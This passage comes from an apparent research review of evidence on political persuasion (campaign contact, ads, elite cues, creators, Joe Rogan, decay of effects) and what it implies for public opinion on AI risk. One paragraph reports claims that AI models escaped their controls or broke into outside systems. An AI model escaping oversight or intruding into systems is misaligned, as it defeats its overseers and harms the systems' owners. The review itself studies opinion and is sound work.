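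According to the first row, a campaign in the last two months before election day wins over about one in every 800 voters it contacts, which is effectively none. In nearly all of their own experiments, Kalla and Broockman also found no effect on whom people supported on election day.

Kalla and Broockman explain this by the party label. In a general election, most people can choose a candidate by party alone. By the last weeks, they have also heard the main arguments from the news and remembered as much as they care to. In a ballot measure, voters decide on a policy, such as a tax or a sentencing law, with no party named beside "yes" or "no". In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party. In both, a campaign can still tell voters something that affects their choice, although the average effect for primaries is too uncertain to rule out no effect.

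Most campaign contact comes from volunteers, paid staff and printed mail, so it is weak evidence of what happens when candidates speak for themselves. In two of the experiments, candidates knocked on doors in person, with estimated gains of 21 points in a general election and 42 in a primary. The margins of error were about 20 and 37 points, so these experiments show little more than that a visit from the candidate probably helped.

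Advertisements have equally modest effects. In *The small effects of political advertising are small*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential race in 59 experiments with 34,000 Americans. In each of 29 weeks, they randomly showed people one or two current campaign advertisements, or one for car insurance. The campaign advertisements changed how favourably people rated a candidate by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale, about 1% of its range. They changed voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

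A small average effect can hide large effects that cancel out, for example if an advertisement attracts Democrats and repels Republicans. Coppock and colleagues found little sign of this. Effects were similar for supporters of both parties, for attacks and positive messages, and for advertisements from candidates and outside groups. *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, which corrects eight minor errors without changing the paper's conclusions, gives the largest estimate for any week as 0.43 points. With samples of 1,000 or 2,000 people a week, a few estimates that large can arise by chance.

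Later work qualifies this slightly. Hewitt, Broockman and Coppock analysed a complete archive of advertising experiments, so unpublished failures could not bias their results. They found small but meaningful differences in how persuasive the advertisements were, and common theories about what persuades people were little help in predicting which would do best. Groups that warn about AI may therefore learn more by testing several versions of a message than by asking experienced campaigners to pick one.

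### Would a warning about AI do better?

These results are a poor guide to AI risk in one respect, because a longtime Republican voter already knows which of two candidates to choose but may have no view on whether governments should ban superintelligence. A question about AI policy is more like a ballot measure, where campaigns persuaded about three of every hundred voters they contacted. Survey answers are also easier to change than votes.

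Coppock and colleagues' results don't fit this explanation neatly. If people are easier to persuade without a party label to follow, advertisements should have worked better during the primaries. They worked slightly worse, though the difference could be due to chance. One possible reason is that most Americans had already made up their minds by the spring of 2016 about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, who had received more exposure than any warning about AI has.

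The third row of Kalla and Broockman's table shows that campaigns that contacted voters months before an election often persuaded them, but the effect had disappeared by election day. Kalla and Broockman think this happened because voters had since heard the other side and been reminded of their party. Opinion on AI risk may now be at a similar early stage, when one talk or letter can change it. If so, some of that change will disappear once companies and politicians who oppose regulation campaign just as hard.

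### When a politician's appeal divides people by party

An elite cue is a signal from a politician or other prominent figure about which position to take. Broockman and Butler's short letters from legislators were nearly pure cues because they gave almost no reasons. The letters shifted recipients' opinions, but few recipients knew the legislators well enough to dislike them.

People can turn against a position when someone they dislike takes it. Suppose half of each party supports a pause on AI development. A prominent Democrat then endorses it, and support rises to 58% among Democrats and falls to 42% among Republicans. If the parties are the same size, national support is still 50%, and a poll that reported only the total would show no change. Boise State Public Radio's *Presidential Speeches* (2012) describes a similar argument by the journalist Ezra Klein, who wrote that a president's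 speech for a policy can energize his opponents without persuading anyone else.

A leader's criticism can divide opinion by party even on subjects that previously had nothing to do with party. Endres, Panagopoulos and Green (2020) studied companies that Trump criticised on Twitter while he was president. Democrats and Republicans had rated these companies similarly, but their ratings moved apart after his criticism. The effect was strong at first and faded after a few months. Apple, which prominent Democrats were criticising at the same time, was an exception.

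Mentioning a president may be enough to shift opinion. In an experiment by the political scientist Ben Noble, Republicans read about a Republican senator's speech on policy. When the senator mentioned President Biden, readers approved of the senator more and became more opposed to compromise.

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sides with the Democrats, appealed directly on X for an immediate pause in advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence. NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026) reports that he described superintelligence as a mind smarter than any human and beyond human control. His argument did not depend on party; his office pointed to incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped their controls or broken into outside systems, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces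 Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

On 23 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled the full proposal. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, halt work on the most advanced systems until the department wrote safety rules, and allow prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it had little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress.

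President Trump had taken the opposite side the day before, in a speech to the United Nations. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said of superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He also said that his government would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its documents, so he and Sanders may not have meant the same thing by the word. Most people who hear that the president supports superintelligence and Sanders opposes it won't notice this possible difference. Casar replied by contrasting the experts' warnings with Trump's wish to encourage the technology. He was criticising a president by name in a policy dispute, as the senator did in Noble's experiment.

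Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September, before Trump's UN speech. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) breaks down the results by how people voted in 2024. On both the right and the left, 17% of voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. In total, 61% of voters on the right and 72% on the left saw at least a moderate risk.

The two sides were further apart on what to do. The left favored a pause over continued development by 58% to 28%, and the right by only 44% to 40%. Cues could produce this pattern, because Sanders had been clearer about which policy to support than about how likely extinction was. Trump had also rejected a ban by 17 September, when Blaze Media reported the poll, so some respondents may already have known his position. But many Republicans dislike regulation of any industry, and that alone could explain the pattern. To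 find out whether either man widened the gap, researchers would have to tell some randomly chosen people where the two stand, without telling the others.

The dispute does not yet fully follow party lines. Trump's resistance to oversight put him at odds with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Many people, however, distrust the leaders of AI companies. If well-known Republicans also called for a pause, Republican voters would receive conflicting cues, and opinion might divide less sharply.

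Sanders may still have made more people think about superintelligence, including people who disagree with him. PolicyEd's *How Much Can Leaders Shape or Lead Mass Opinion?* (2023), from Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues that leaders can't change people's views on issues that affect their daily lives but can change how much attention those issues get. The risk of extinction from AI doesn't yet affect people's daily lives, so a leader might be able to change their views on it as well as how much attention it gets.

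### The same message from a scientist or a journalist

To test whether the messenger matters, researchers have to keep the message the same and change only who delivers it, because politicians, researchers and reporters usually say different things about AI. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, did this for AI's effects on the environment. They randomly divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Four groups read either a positive text about saving energy or a negative one about the electricity AI consumes. Each text came either from a scientist or from a news outlet reporting scientists' findings. The fifth group read nothing.

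Participants then rated AI's impact on the environment from −100 to 100. The table shows how far each text moved the average rating, compared with the group that read nothing.

| Text | From a scientist | From a news outlet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content of the text changed people's beliefs a great deal, but the messenger made almost no difference. Brodeur and colleagues also asked about regulation, subsidies, future use of AI and household appliances. Among these outcomes, the messenger affected only people's preference for a fridge with AI, which the positive text increased more when it came from a scientist. With so many outcomes, that one result could easily be due to chance.

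The experiment could have missed smaller differences, though. The gap for fridges was 9 points on the same 200-point scale, and it was barely statistically significant. On questions where answers varied by a similar amount, the experiment would usually have missed a true gap of less than about 8 points, or 4% of the scale. Most warnings about extinction move answers by 1% to 7% of the scale, so a messenger could increase a warning's effect by half without an experiment of this size detecting it.

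The experiments with articles and clips about AI risk don't fill this gap, because none of them kept a warning the same while changing who gave it. Brodeur and colleagues' study also left out much of what separates direct communication from press coverage in practice. Participants read a few sentences under a label, without hearing a voice, asking a question or recognising someone they had followed for years, and no journalist had shortened the scientist's case or added a critic.

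Who makes a claim may also matter more when the claim is about extinction than when it is about electricity use, which can be measured. Someone who reads that AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity has to decide how much to trust the judgement of the person who made the estimate.

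## What podcasts and online creators change through repeated exposure

Someone who follows a podcaster or YouTuber may hear from that person every week for years, mostly about things other than politics. Many followers come to feel that they know and trust the person, a one-sided relationship that researchers call a parasocial bond. This bond could make a warning about AI more persuasive than the same warning from a stranger. Hearing the warning many times could also make it more persuasive. The best tests of both ideas come from American elections.

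### Five new creators for five months

In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. In August 2024 they encouraged most of them to follow five new creators, which an algorithm picked to suit each person's interests. They surveyed everyone again in late October, just before the presidential election, and in January 2025.

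People were randomly assigned one of three kinds of creator to follow. Political creators covered news and current affairs from a progressive and often partisan standpoint, and about 77% of their videos were political. The occasionally political creators mostly made videos about subjects such as food, fashion and celebrities. A programme called the Better Internet Initiative paid them to make about ten fact-checked, non-partisan videos a year on climate, democracy, the economy or health, and about 20% of their videos were political. Non-political creators made content such as comedy sketches and travel videos. They served as a placebo because following them also meant more time on social media, but without the progressive message.

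Some of the study's authors manage the Better Internet Initiative. They helped design the experiment and interpret the results but had no access to the data.

A third of the people assigned to each kind of creator received only the recommendations. Another third could also earn $1 for each creator they followed. The rest could earn $20 in each of nine fortnightly quizzes by correctly answering at least four of five questions about their creators. The questions covered non-political details so that the quizzes wouldn't teach anyone about politics. A separate group received no recommendations, only a text message and email every two weeks summarising the initiative's points. A control group received nothing.

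Without the quizzes, people watched far less. Quiz participants reported watching 11 to 15 more videos per creator than the control group, or roughly 60 in total. They watched over nine times as much in weeks when a quiz was open, probably because many were studying for it. Chmel and colleagues base their main results on the quiz groups, which had about 360 people each.

They suggest that these results may understate creators' influence, because people who choose a creator for themselves probably form a stronger bond. This is reasonable, but people often choose political creators they already agree with, which leaves less room for persuasion. Participants may also have paid closer attention than ordinary followers do, because they hoped to win $20.

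### The effects on knowledge, attitudes and votes

The table shows how the quiz groups and the text-message group differed from the control group.

| Outcome | Occasionally political creators | Political creators | Non-political creators | Text messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about political news answered correctly, October (points) | +10 | +19 | +5 | +4 |
| Liberal policy attitudes, October (standard deviations) | +0.05 | +0.03 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
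| Liberal policy attitudes, January (standard deviations) | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Gave to a liberal cause, January (points) | +13 | +9 | +6 | +5 |
| Said they had voted for Kamala Harris (points) | −2 | +3 | −4 | −2 |

Chmel and colleagues report that progressive creators shifted policy attitudes by about 0.1 standard deviations, but this figure is relative to non-political creators. In October, people following either kind of progressive creator were 0.12 to 0.15 standard deviations more liberal than people following non-political ones, mostly because the non-political group moved to the right. Compared with the control group, the progressive creators had small effects on policy attitudes that could be due to chance.

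Chmel and colleagues think the non-political group moved right because its members spent more time on social media, where the content was more conservative than they were. If so, the non-political group is the right comparison for measuring the progressive videos' effect, since all three groups spent extra time online. But the rightward shift was borderline significant and had disappeared by January, and if it was due to chance, the 0.1 figure is too high.

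The donation result is stronger. In January each participant divided $100 among charities and campaign groups, and the researchers funded 50 of these allocations, chosen at random. In the control group, 61% gave to at least one liberal cause. The share was 13 percentage points higher among people with occasionally political creators and 9 points higher among those with political creators. Giving to conservative causes barely changed. But participants weren't spending their own money, and even the non-political creators raised liberal giving by 6 points.

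Chmel and colleagues combined attitudes, donations and votes into one index, which they hadn't planned in advance. On this index, the progressive creators moved people 0.08 to 0.10 standard deviations to the left of the control group in January.

People assigned to political creators were 3 percentage points more likely than the control group to say they had voted for Harris, with a margin of error of about 5 points. They were no more likely to vote for Democratic House or Senate candidates.

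None of the creators made people more likely to register, vote or attend a protest. Chmel and colleagues checked registration and turnout against official voter records, so this result doesn't rely only on self-reports. The creators also had no consistent effect on which issues people considered most important. By contrast, Fox News viewers who watched CNN changed their priorities more readily than their votes.

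After Chmel and colleagues adjusted their results for 94 comparisons, the gains in political knowledge and donations held up best. Up to 30% of the attitude results that had looked significant before the adjustment could be false positives.

Participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted (demand effects), since 73% guessed that the study was about creators' effects on political attitudes. But people doing this would probably have exaggerated how politically active they were, and the experiment shows no sign of that. Participants who followed occasionally political creators also didn't notice their feeds becoming more liberal, so they had less basis for guessing which answers the researchers wanted.

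### Trust and volume

Chmel and colleagues identify two ways creators could have changed people's views. Political creators could have done so through the volume of their political content, which led followers to rely on them. People assigned to political creators were 9.5 percentage points more likely to say they would turn to creators first for political information. Creators who discussed politics only occasionally could have changed views through trust. By January, participants rated them 0.29 points more trustworthy than political creators on a five-point scale.

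The argument for trust depends on the effect per video. Each person watched roughly 60 videos, of which about 12 were political if the creators were occasionally political and about 46 if the creators were political. The two kinds of creator had similar effects on policy attitudes, so each political video from an occasionally political creator seems to have shifted attitudes about four times as much as one from a political creator.

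That ratio is unreliable because the effects used to calculate it are uncertain and because it depends on the assumption that only the political videos changed anyone's views. In addition, the survey's policy questions were about the four subjects that the Better Internet Initiative paid its creators to discuss, while political creators spent much of their time on parties and candidates.

The evidence that people formed parasocial bonds is better. Before the experiment, participants rated their connection to creators they already followed at an average of 2.8 out of 5. By October, people assigned non-political creators rated their connection to them at 2.6, and the other two groups' ratings were slightly higher. So within about ten weeks, people felt roughly as close to creators an algorithm had picked as to those they had picked themselves. They felt "very" or "extremely" connected to about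 a quarter of the assigned creators.

It is less clear whether the bonds made people easier to persuade. The progressive creators had larger effects on people who felt more connected to them and trusted them more. But participants gave these ratings after months of watching, and coming to agree with a creator may have made them trust that creator more. When Chmel and colleagues instead used ratings predicted from what they knew about each person beforehand, the pattern was similar but less certain. Participants also trusted the occasionally political creators more than the political ones but felt no closer to them, so bonds can't easily explain that difference in trust.

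The text messages provide another comparison because they made similar points without a familiar face. Neither kind of progressive creator changed policy attitudes detectably more than the messages did, but the occasionally political creators did 8 points better on donations. This suggests that a person can add something to the message. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of trust, though, because people in the quiz groups also spent far more time on the material and could earn money for remembering it.

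### Do creators outdo television and campaigns?

Chmel and colleagues conclude that creators shifted opinions more than partisan media or campaign outreach usually do. They compare their results with Broockman and Kalla's experiment, in which Fox News viewers watched CNN, and with Spenkuch and Toniatti's estimate of the effect of television advertisements, but the amounts of exposure were very different.

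| | Creators | CNN | Television advertisements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure | About 60 short videos over nearly five months | About 23 hours over four weeks | 21 more advertisements for one party than the other |
| Approximate total time | 53 to 88 minutes | 23 hours | 10 minutes |
| Audience | Social media users aged 18 to 45 | Regular Fox News viewers | Voters in presidential elections |
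| Payment | $20 per quiz passed | $15 an hour | None |
| Effect | 0.08 to 0.10 standard deviations | 0.05 to 0.07 standard deviations | 0.3 points of vote share |

The times for creators assume that people watched 60 videos of typical length to the end. The typical video lasted 53 seconds for occasionally political creators and 88 seconds for political ones. The time for advertisements assumes that each lasted 30 seconds.

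On these figures, an hour of the creators' content moved people by about 0.07 to 0.09 standard deviations, around 30 times as much as an hour of CNN (0.002 to 0.003). But the effect probably doesn't grow in proportion to hours of exposure, and the twentieth hour of CNN may have added very little.

The audiences differed too. The Fox News viewers disliked CNN, whereas Chmel and colleagues recruited younger people, more of them Democrats than Republicans, and matched them with creators they were likely to enjoy. These participants passed 63% of the quizzes on average and so earned about $113 each for roughly an hour of video, which gave them a much stronger reason to pay attention than the $15 an hour paid to the Fox News viewers.

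Television advertisements compare much better with political creators when their effects are measured per hour. If ten minutes of advertisements shifts the vote by 0.3 points, an hour would shift it by about 1.7. The creators' 3-point effect on voting for Harris took about 88 minutes, or 2 points an hour. The margin of error is too wide to tell which hourly effect is larger.

Whether creators look more persuasive than campaigns depends on the outcome measured. Kalla and Broockman found that campaign contact late in a general election has almost no effect on votes. Chmel and colleagues also found almost no effect of political creators on votes, about 0.01 standard deviations when they combined presidential, House and Senate votes. Creators look stronger than campaigns partly because Chmel and colleagues also measured policy attitudes and donations, which are probably easier to change than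 votes.

### Joe Rogan and young men's votes

The podcast *The Joe Rogan Experience* mixes long interviews with comedy, sport and occasional politics. Its listeners chose the show, so comparing them with other people would reveal little about its effects.

*The Joe Rogan Effect* (Ash, Galletta and colleagues, 2026) gets around this problem by using visits from the Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC) as a substitute for random assignment. The UFC stages mixed martial arts fights around the United States, and Rogan has long been its lead commentator. When it comes to a city, people there become more interested in him.

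They first checked that the visits increased Rogan's audience. Local searches for him rose during the quarter of the event and fell back in the next. Young men also listened to him more, mainly in the 150 days after an event, according to data from a company that tracks online viewing and listening.

Ash and colleagues then used official records of who voted in party primaries to measure how much more voting changed after a UFC event among men aged 19 to 28 than among young women and older people in the same county. They compared groups within a county because the UFC might choose cities where politics was already changing. A local economic boom that moved everyone towards the Republicans, for example, would cancel out.

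Rogan's politics had changed during this period. In show transcripts classified by an AI model, support for Bernie Sanders was most common around the 2016 and 2020 elections, while support for Donald Trump rose sharply before the 2024 election. *From Punchlines to Politics* (2025), which covers 2,175 episodes, also found that social and political content had increased. Its survey of 1,600 people related listening to voting in 2024, but those listeners had also chosen the show.

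Young men's votes moved in the same direction as Rogan's show. In primaries with Sanders on the ballot, a recent UFC event lowered the share of young male primary voters who chose the Republican contest by about 1.5 points, relative to the other groups. In primaries with Trump on the ballot in 2024, it raised that share by about 2.5 points. Across all elections the estimate was −0.8 points, which could be due to chance. This average understates Rogan's influence because the two effects pull in opposite directions and UFC events had no effect in primaries where neither man was running.

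Ash and colleagues tested other explanations. Boxing matches and NASCAR races had no similar effect, so sporting events in general don't explain the results. Young men's votes were not already shifting before the events in the study, and the effects were largest near the venue.

The main threat to the design is that the UFC could influence votes without Rogan. Trump has close ties to the organisation and regularly appears at its fights. Ash and colleagues answer that this can't explain why UFC events helped Sanders in 2016 and 2020. That is a good defence of the Sanders result, but some of the larger effect in 2024 could still come from Trump's popularity with fight fans. The lack of any effect in primaries without Trump doesn't rule this out, because a direct link between Trump and the UFC would also produce it.

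The 2.5-point effect on votes is also hard to explain, because young men appear to have heard so little extra political content. A UFC event raised the chance that a young man would listen to Rogan on a given day by just under half a percentage point. Over 150 days, that adds about 0.7 days of listening per young man. Only 8.5% of the show's content has a political slant, so even if every extra day meant a full three-hour episode, young men heard about ten more minutes of slanted politics on average. The tracking data may miss a lot of listening, or a few young men may have become regular listeners. If neither is true, something besides the podcast probably contributed.

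The evidence that UFC events increased Rogan's audience is even weaker for the Sanders years. The tracking data began only in the 2020s, so the evidence for earlier events comes from Google searches, which don't show the searcher's age or sex.

### A week of political TikTok

*What Is the Effect of Political Influencers on TikTok?* (Alsharawy, Anstett and Landgrave, 2026) found no effect on political attitudes. In 2023, the researchers randomly divided University of Missouri students into three groups. Each day, one group watched popular videos by Democratic-leaning influencers, another watched Republican-leaning ones and the third watched mostly animal videos. Landgrave told Colorado Arts and Sciences Magazine that the experiment lasted a week (*TikTok doesn't change minds—it changes moods*, 2026), and Campaigns & Elections also reported a week (*TikTok Isn't Changing Political Views, a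 New Study Suggests*), but Chmel and colleagues describe it as a month long.

The political videos did affect the students' moods. Whichever party the videos favoured, the students who watched them reported more sadness, anxiety and anger than those who watched animal videos. Landgrave says that the influencers relied on emotion rather than argument because their videos were so short.

The result doesn't necessarily conflict with the five-month experiment. The students had only a week to get to know the influencers, and the videos weren't matched to their interests. We would expect this result if trust builds slowly, but also if short political videos don't persuade people. Since Chmel and colleagues found only small changes in policy attitudes after ten weeks, a similar effect could easily have gone undetected after one.

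Watching alarming clips about AI for a week might make people more worried without changing their estimate of the risk or the policies they support.

### One guest appearance or a host who returns to the subject

An AI researcher who appears once on a popular podcast reaches an audience whose bond is with the host. Listeners may extend some of their trust to the guest, especially if the host seems convinced, but none of these studies measured how much. Ash and colleagues classified whole transcripts, so their measure of the show's support for Sanders or Trump includes what guests said as well as what Rogan said.

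Judging by the five-month experiment, a single short video would shift opinion very little. If all 60 videos contributed equally to a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, each would add less than 0.002 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, that is less than a tenth of a percentage point.

A long interview contains much more, however. If people watch 12% of a three-hour interview, as they did with The Inside View's most popular podcasts, they see about 22 minutes of it. That is twice as long as Chmel and colleagues' participants spent watching political videos from the occasionally political creators over the whole experiment. One good interview could match months of occasional videos if persuasion depends on the amount of argument people hear, but probably not if they have to get to know the speaker first.

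A host who returns to the subject can do both, and can also answer doubts that listeners raise in the meantime. But Rogan's example shows that a host doesn't always move opinion in the same direction. A guest who warns about AI can't prevent the host from interviewing an optimistic AI executive a month later. If the host comes to agree with the executive, later episodes could undo the first one's effect.

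The occasionally political creators most resemble a host who isn't known for talking about AI. The Better Internet Initiative asked them for about ten videos a year, which left most of their output unchanged. The Berkeley fellowship's 60% quota is closer to the output of the political creators, who had similar effects on policy attitudes but won less trust. A single sponsored episode, like the one ControlAI paid SciShow to make, is more like a guest appearance.

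Creators who suddenly change the subject can also lose their audience's interest. Chmel and colleagues cite a study by Kim and York of Instagram influencers who began posting about politics after the war between Israel and Hamas started. The influencers' most loyal followers, who had commented often for years, became less engaged.

These findings apply only loosely to AI risk. The progressive creators discussed familiar subjects, such as health care and the cost of living, during an election. Chmel and colleagues found signs that creators had more influence on people who had previously seen less political content, which would favour a creator who introduces AI risk to a new audience. But extinction is further from most people's lives than the price of medicine, and followers who trust a creator's opinion on recipes or fights may not trust it on superintelligence.

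## How effects grow with repetition and fade with time

Participants in the five-month creator experiment watched about 60 short videos each. Dividing the total effect by 60 gives an average per video, but we can't tell from that average whether the sixtieth video changed opinions as much as the first. We also can't tell from one survey how long a changed opinion lasts.

### Three possible dose-response curves

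A dose-response curve shows how an effect changes with the amount of exposure. If the effect is proportional, every exposure adds the same amount. With diminishing returns, each exposure adds less than the one before, perhaps because people already know the argument. With a threshold, the message has no effect until people have encountered it several times. For example, someone might dismiss the idea of extinction from AI until enough different people have mentioned it. The effects in the table are invented and given in percentage points.

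| Times a person sees the message | Proportional | Diminishing | Threshold at four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.75 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 5.6 | 6 |
| 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

All three curves reach about 6 points after eight exposures, so comparing eight exposures with none wouldn't distinguish between them. Researchers would have to randomly assign people to several numbers of exposures, such as none, one, two, four and eight, and question everyone at the same interval after the last exposure.

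How the effect grows with repetition determines whether a campaign persuades more people by reaching a large audience once or a smaller one repeatedly. Suppose a campaign can pay for 8 million exposures. With diminishing returns, showing the message once to 8 million people persuades 240,000 of them, while showing it eight times to 1 million people persuades only 60,000. This would favour a news story that reaches a huge audience once. With the threshold, a single exposure persuades nobody, and the best plan is to reach 2 million people four times each, which persuades 120,000. This would favour a podcast host whose listeners return every week. If the effect is proportional to the number of exposures, the campaign persuades 60,000 people however it divides the exposures.

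### One article or two

A team of political scientists tried to measure what a second exposure adds. In November 2017 they began surveying 7,385 Americans in three rounds, a week apart. In the first two rounds, people read a Fox News article against legalising marijuana, an MSNBC article in favour of it, or an article about grocery shopping. In each of these rounds, the researchers randomly assigned articles to half the participants and let the others choose. In the third round, people only answered questions.

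To see whether effects add up, the researchers compared people who read a Fox News article in both weeks with people who read an article about groceries first and a Fox News article second. They found no reliable sign that two articles had more effect than one, but they had too few participants to rule out a larger effect. Only 1,192 people were assigned an article in both weeks, and they were spread over nine combinations of articles with at most 148 people in each. The effect of two Fox News articles could have been anywhere from about −5 to 5.7 times the effect of one, a range that fits all three curves.

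The researchers calculated that a proper test would need 36,439 people to compare all nine combinations, or 12,146 to compare only three, even if the second article moved opinion as much as the first. They concluded that most researchers could not run such experiments. This seems too pessimistic, because their articles had small effects. The Fox News article moved opinion by 0.13 standard deviations and the MSNBC article by 0.06, and either result could be due to chance. An experiment with articles twice as persuasive would need only a quarter as many people, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect.

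The articles were also a week apart, so some of the first one's effect may have faded before people read the second. If half of it had faded, two equally persuasive articles would have only 1.5 times the effect of one. That would look like diminishing returns even if the second article added as much as the first.

Smaller experiments provide a little evidence of diminishing returns. Levendusky found that a second partisan editorial had a further effect, though a smaller one than the first, and Lecheler and de Vreese found that repetition may add nothing.

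The team has better evidence on how long an effect lasts. In July 2021 they ran two more experiments on whether regulators should break up large technology companies, a subject closer to AI policy than marijuana is. People read two articles or watched one clip, then picked which of nine companies they would break up. The MSNBC clip raised the average number by 0.49 companies and the Fox News clip lowered it by 0.31. A week later the effects had shrunk to 0.23 and 0.11.

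The results for articles were less consistent. Over the week, the effect of the MSNBC articles grew from 0.17 to 0.24 companies, while the effect of the Fox News articles shrank from 0.21 to about zero. An article is unlikely to become more persuasive a week after people read it, so chance probably explains much of this difference. The sum of the four effects fell from 1.17 companies to about 0.58, which suggests that roughly half of the change lasted. About half of the participants didn't return for the second survey, but dropping out was unrelated to which message they had seen.

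### Opinion articles that lasted a month

Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, followed readers for longer. They recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, and randomly gave them one of five published opinion articles or nothing. Each article argued for a libertarian position, such as Senator Rand Paul's proposal to replace the tax code with a flat tax. Reading took two to four minutes, and participants answered questions immediately and again 10 and 30 days later.

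The articles had a large immediate effect. They moved the 3,571 participants' views by an average of 0.52 standard deviations, according to *Errata on Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*, whose corrections don't change the paper's conclusions. On a measure where half the control group agreed with the author, about 70% of readers did. About half of the effect remained after ten days, and it had hardly shrunk further by day 30.

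The articles also persuaded people whose jobs involve following policy. In a second experiment with 2,181 journalists, congressional staff and other professionals, the average effect was 0.28 standard deviations.

These figures may be too high. Two of the three researchers worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that paid the participants and whose scholars wrote four of the articles. But the researchers had registered nearly all of their analyses in advance, and Cato had agreed to let them publish whatever they found. Some participants may have remembered their earlier answers and repeated them, so the researchers gave a random half of the participants a distracting task in the second survey. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby also say their estimates may be an upper limit, since newspaper readers skip articles that look dull or disagreeable.

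The researchers estimate that even a very successful opinion article reaches only about 0.2% of American adults. If a tenth of those readers change their minds, national opinion moves by 0.02 percentage points. That shift shrinks to about 0.01 points once half of the effect has faded.

### Advertisements that lasted a few days

Television advertisements for a Texas governor had a strong effect that disappeared much faster. In January 2006, Rick Perry's re-election campaign let researchers randomise when its advertisements started and how often they ran in 18 media markets (areas served by the same television stations). *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) tracked opinion with daily telephone polls. The advertisements improved Perry's standing by 4.7 points in the weeks they aired, according to *The Persuasive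 Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary of the experiment by the research centre J-PAL. A week later the effect was −0.2 points, effectively zero.

*How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) estimated how fast the effects of campaign advertisements fade. It matched about 12,000 interviews from the 2000 presidential race to the advertisements that had run in each person's area over the previous six weeks. Per viewing, advertisements from the day of the interview had 38 times the effect of earlier ones. The effect had a half-life of about four days, compared with one to two days in the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House.

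This study didn't randomise the advertisements, and its half-lives depend on the choice of curve. For the presidential race, an exponential curve, which loses the same share every day, gives a half-life of 11 days, while a power curve, which drops steeply and then levels off, gives two days. The curves that level off fitted the data slightly better, and under them roughly 5% to 10% of the effect remained after six weeks. The opinion articles' effects also dropped and then levelled off, but at about half their initial size.

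Advertisements about issues have done no better than those about candidates. *"Outside Lobbying" over the Airwaves* (2021) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 31,404 voters to three weeks of interest-group advertisements about immigration or transgender nondiscrimination. Three of the four advertisements barely changed opinion, and the effect of the fourth was gone within a day of the last broadcast. However, *Testing Overall and Synergistic Campaign Effects in a Partisan Statewide Election*, a field experiment in the 2014 race for Texas governor, found some lasting changes in attitudes towards the candidate when a campaign combined several kinds of contact.

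### Why the articles lasted longer

The articles gave people reasons, while Perry's advertisement mostly showed images of Texan landscapes, classrooms and doctors' offices as the governor said he was proud of the state. Such an advertisement can briefly bring a pleasant thought to mind, which psychologists call priming, but it leaves viewers with little to remember. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby suggest that an article both primes and informs readers, and that the priming fades within days while the information stays. This would explain why half of the articles' effect disappeared by day ten and the other half remained at day 30.

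The immigration and transgender advertisements fit this explanation less well, because they were about policies. Voters remembered a fact from one of them, but people can remember a fact without changing their opinion, as with the German news readers who learned that crime had fallen. An advertisement also has room for far less argument than an article that takes several minutes to read.

Novelty may matter too. In *What Moves Public Opinion?*, Page, Shapiro and Dempsey (1987) argue that news won't change opinion if it repeats what people have heard for months, but that credible new information can. Most participants had probably thought little about how the railway company Amtrak spends its money, while Texans already knew Governor Perry. But novelty explains the size of an effect better than how long it lasts, since Perry's advertisements worked well while they were on the air.

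Opposing messages are another possible reason, because voters in an election soon hear from the other side. But they can't be the whole explanation, because one of the five opinion articles defended climate sceptics, and about half of its effect also remained after a month, though its readers must have come across plenty of contrary views in that time.

Hill and colleagues put more weight on how hard people think. Someone who evaluates a message as it arrives can keep a new opinion after forgetting the details. Most people instead form an opinion when a pollster asks, using whatever they remember, so the message's effect lasts only as long as their memory of it. In an experiment by Chong and Druckman, most people's opinions on urban growth had largely moved back three weeks after they read a strong argument, and only the few who most enjoyed thinking hard had kept their new opinions.

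For AI risk, this suggests that a message's length and the attention people give it may matter more than whether it comes from an individual or a journalist. A two-hour interview and a long newspaper article could both leave a lasting impression on people who finish them, while the effects of a clip and a headline might both disappear within a week. Nobody has tested this by presenting the same argument in both formats and measuring opinion a month later. News of real events may also have a longer effect than either kind of persuasion. Hill and colleagues estimated from a graph that the effect of American casualties on support for the Iraq War had a half-life of about 30 days.

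### Zaller's model: receiving and accepting a message

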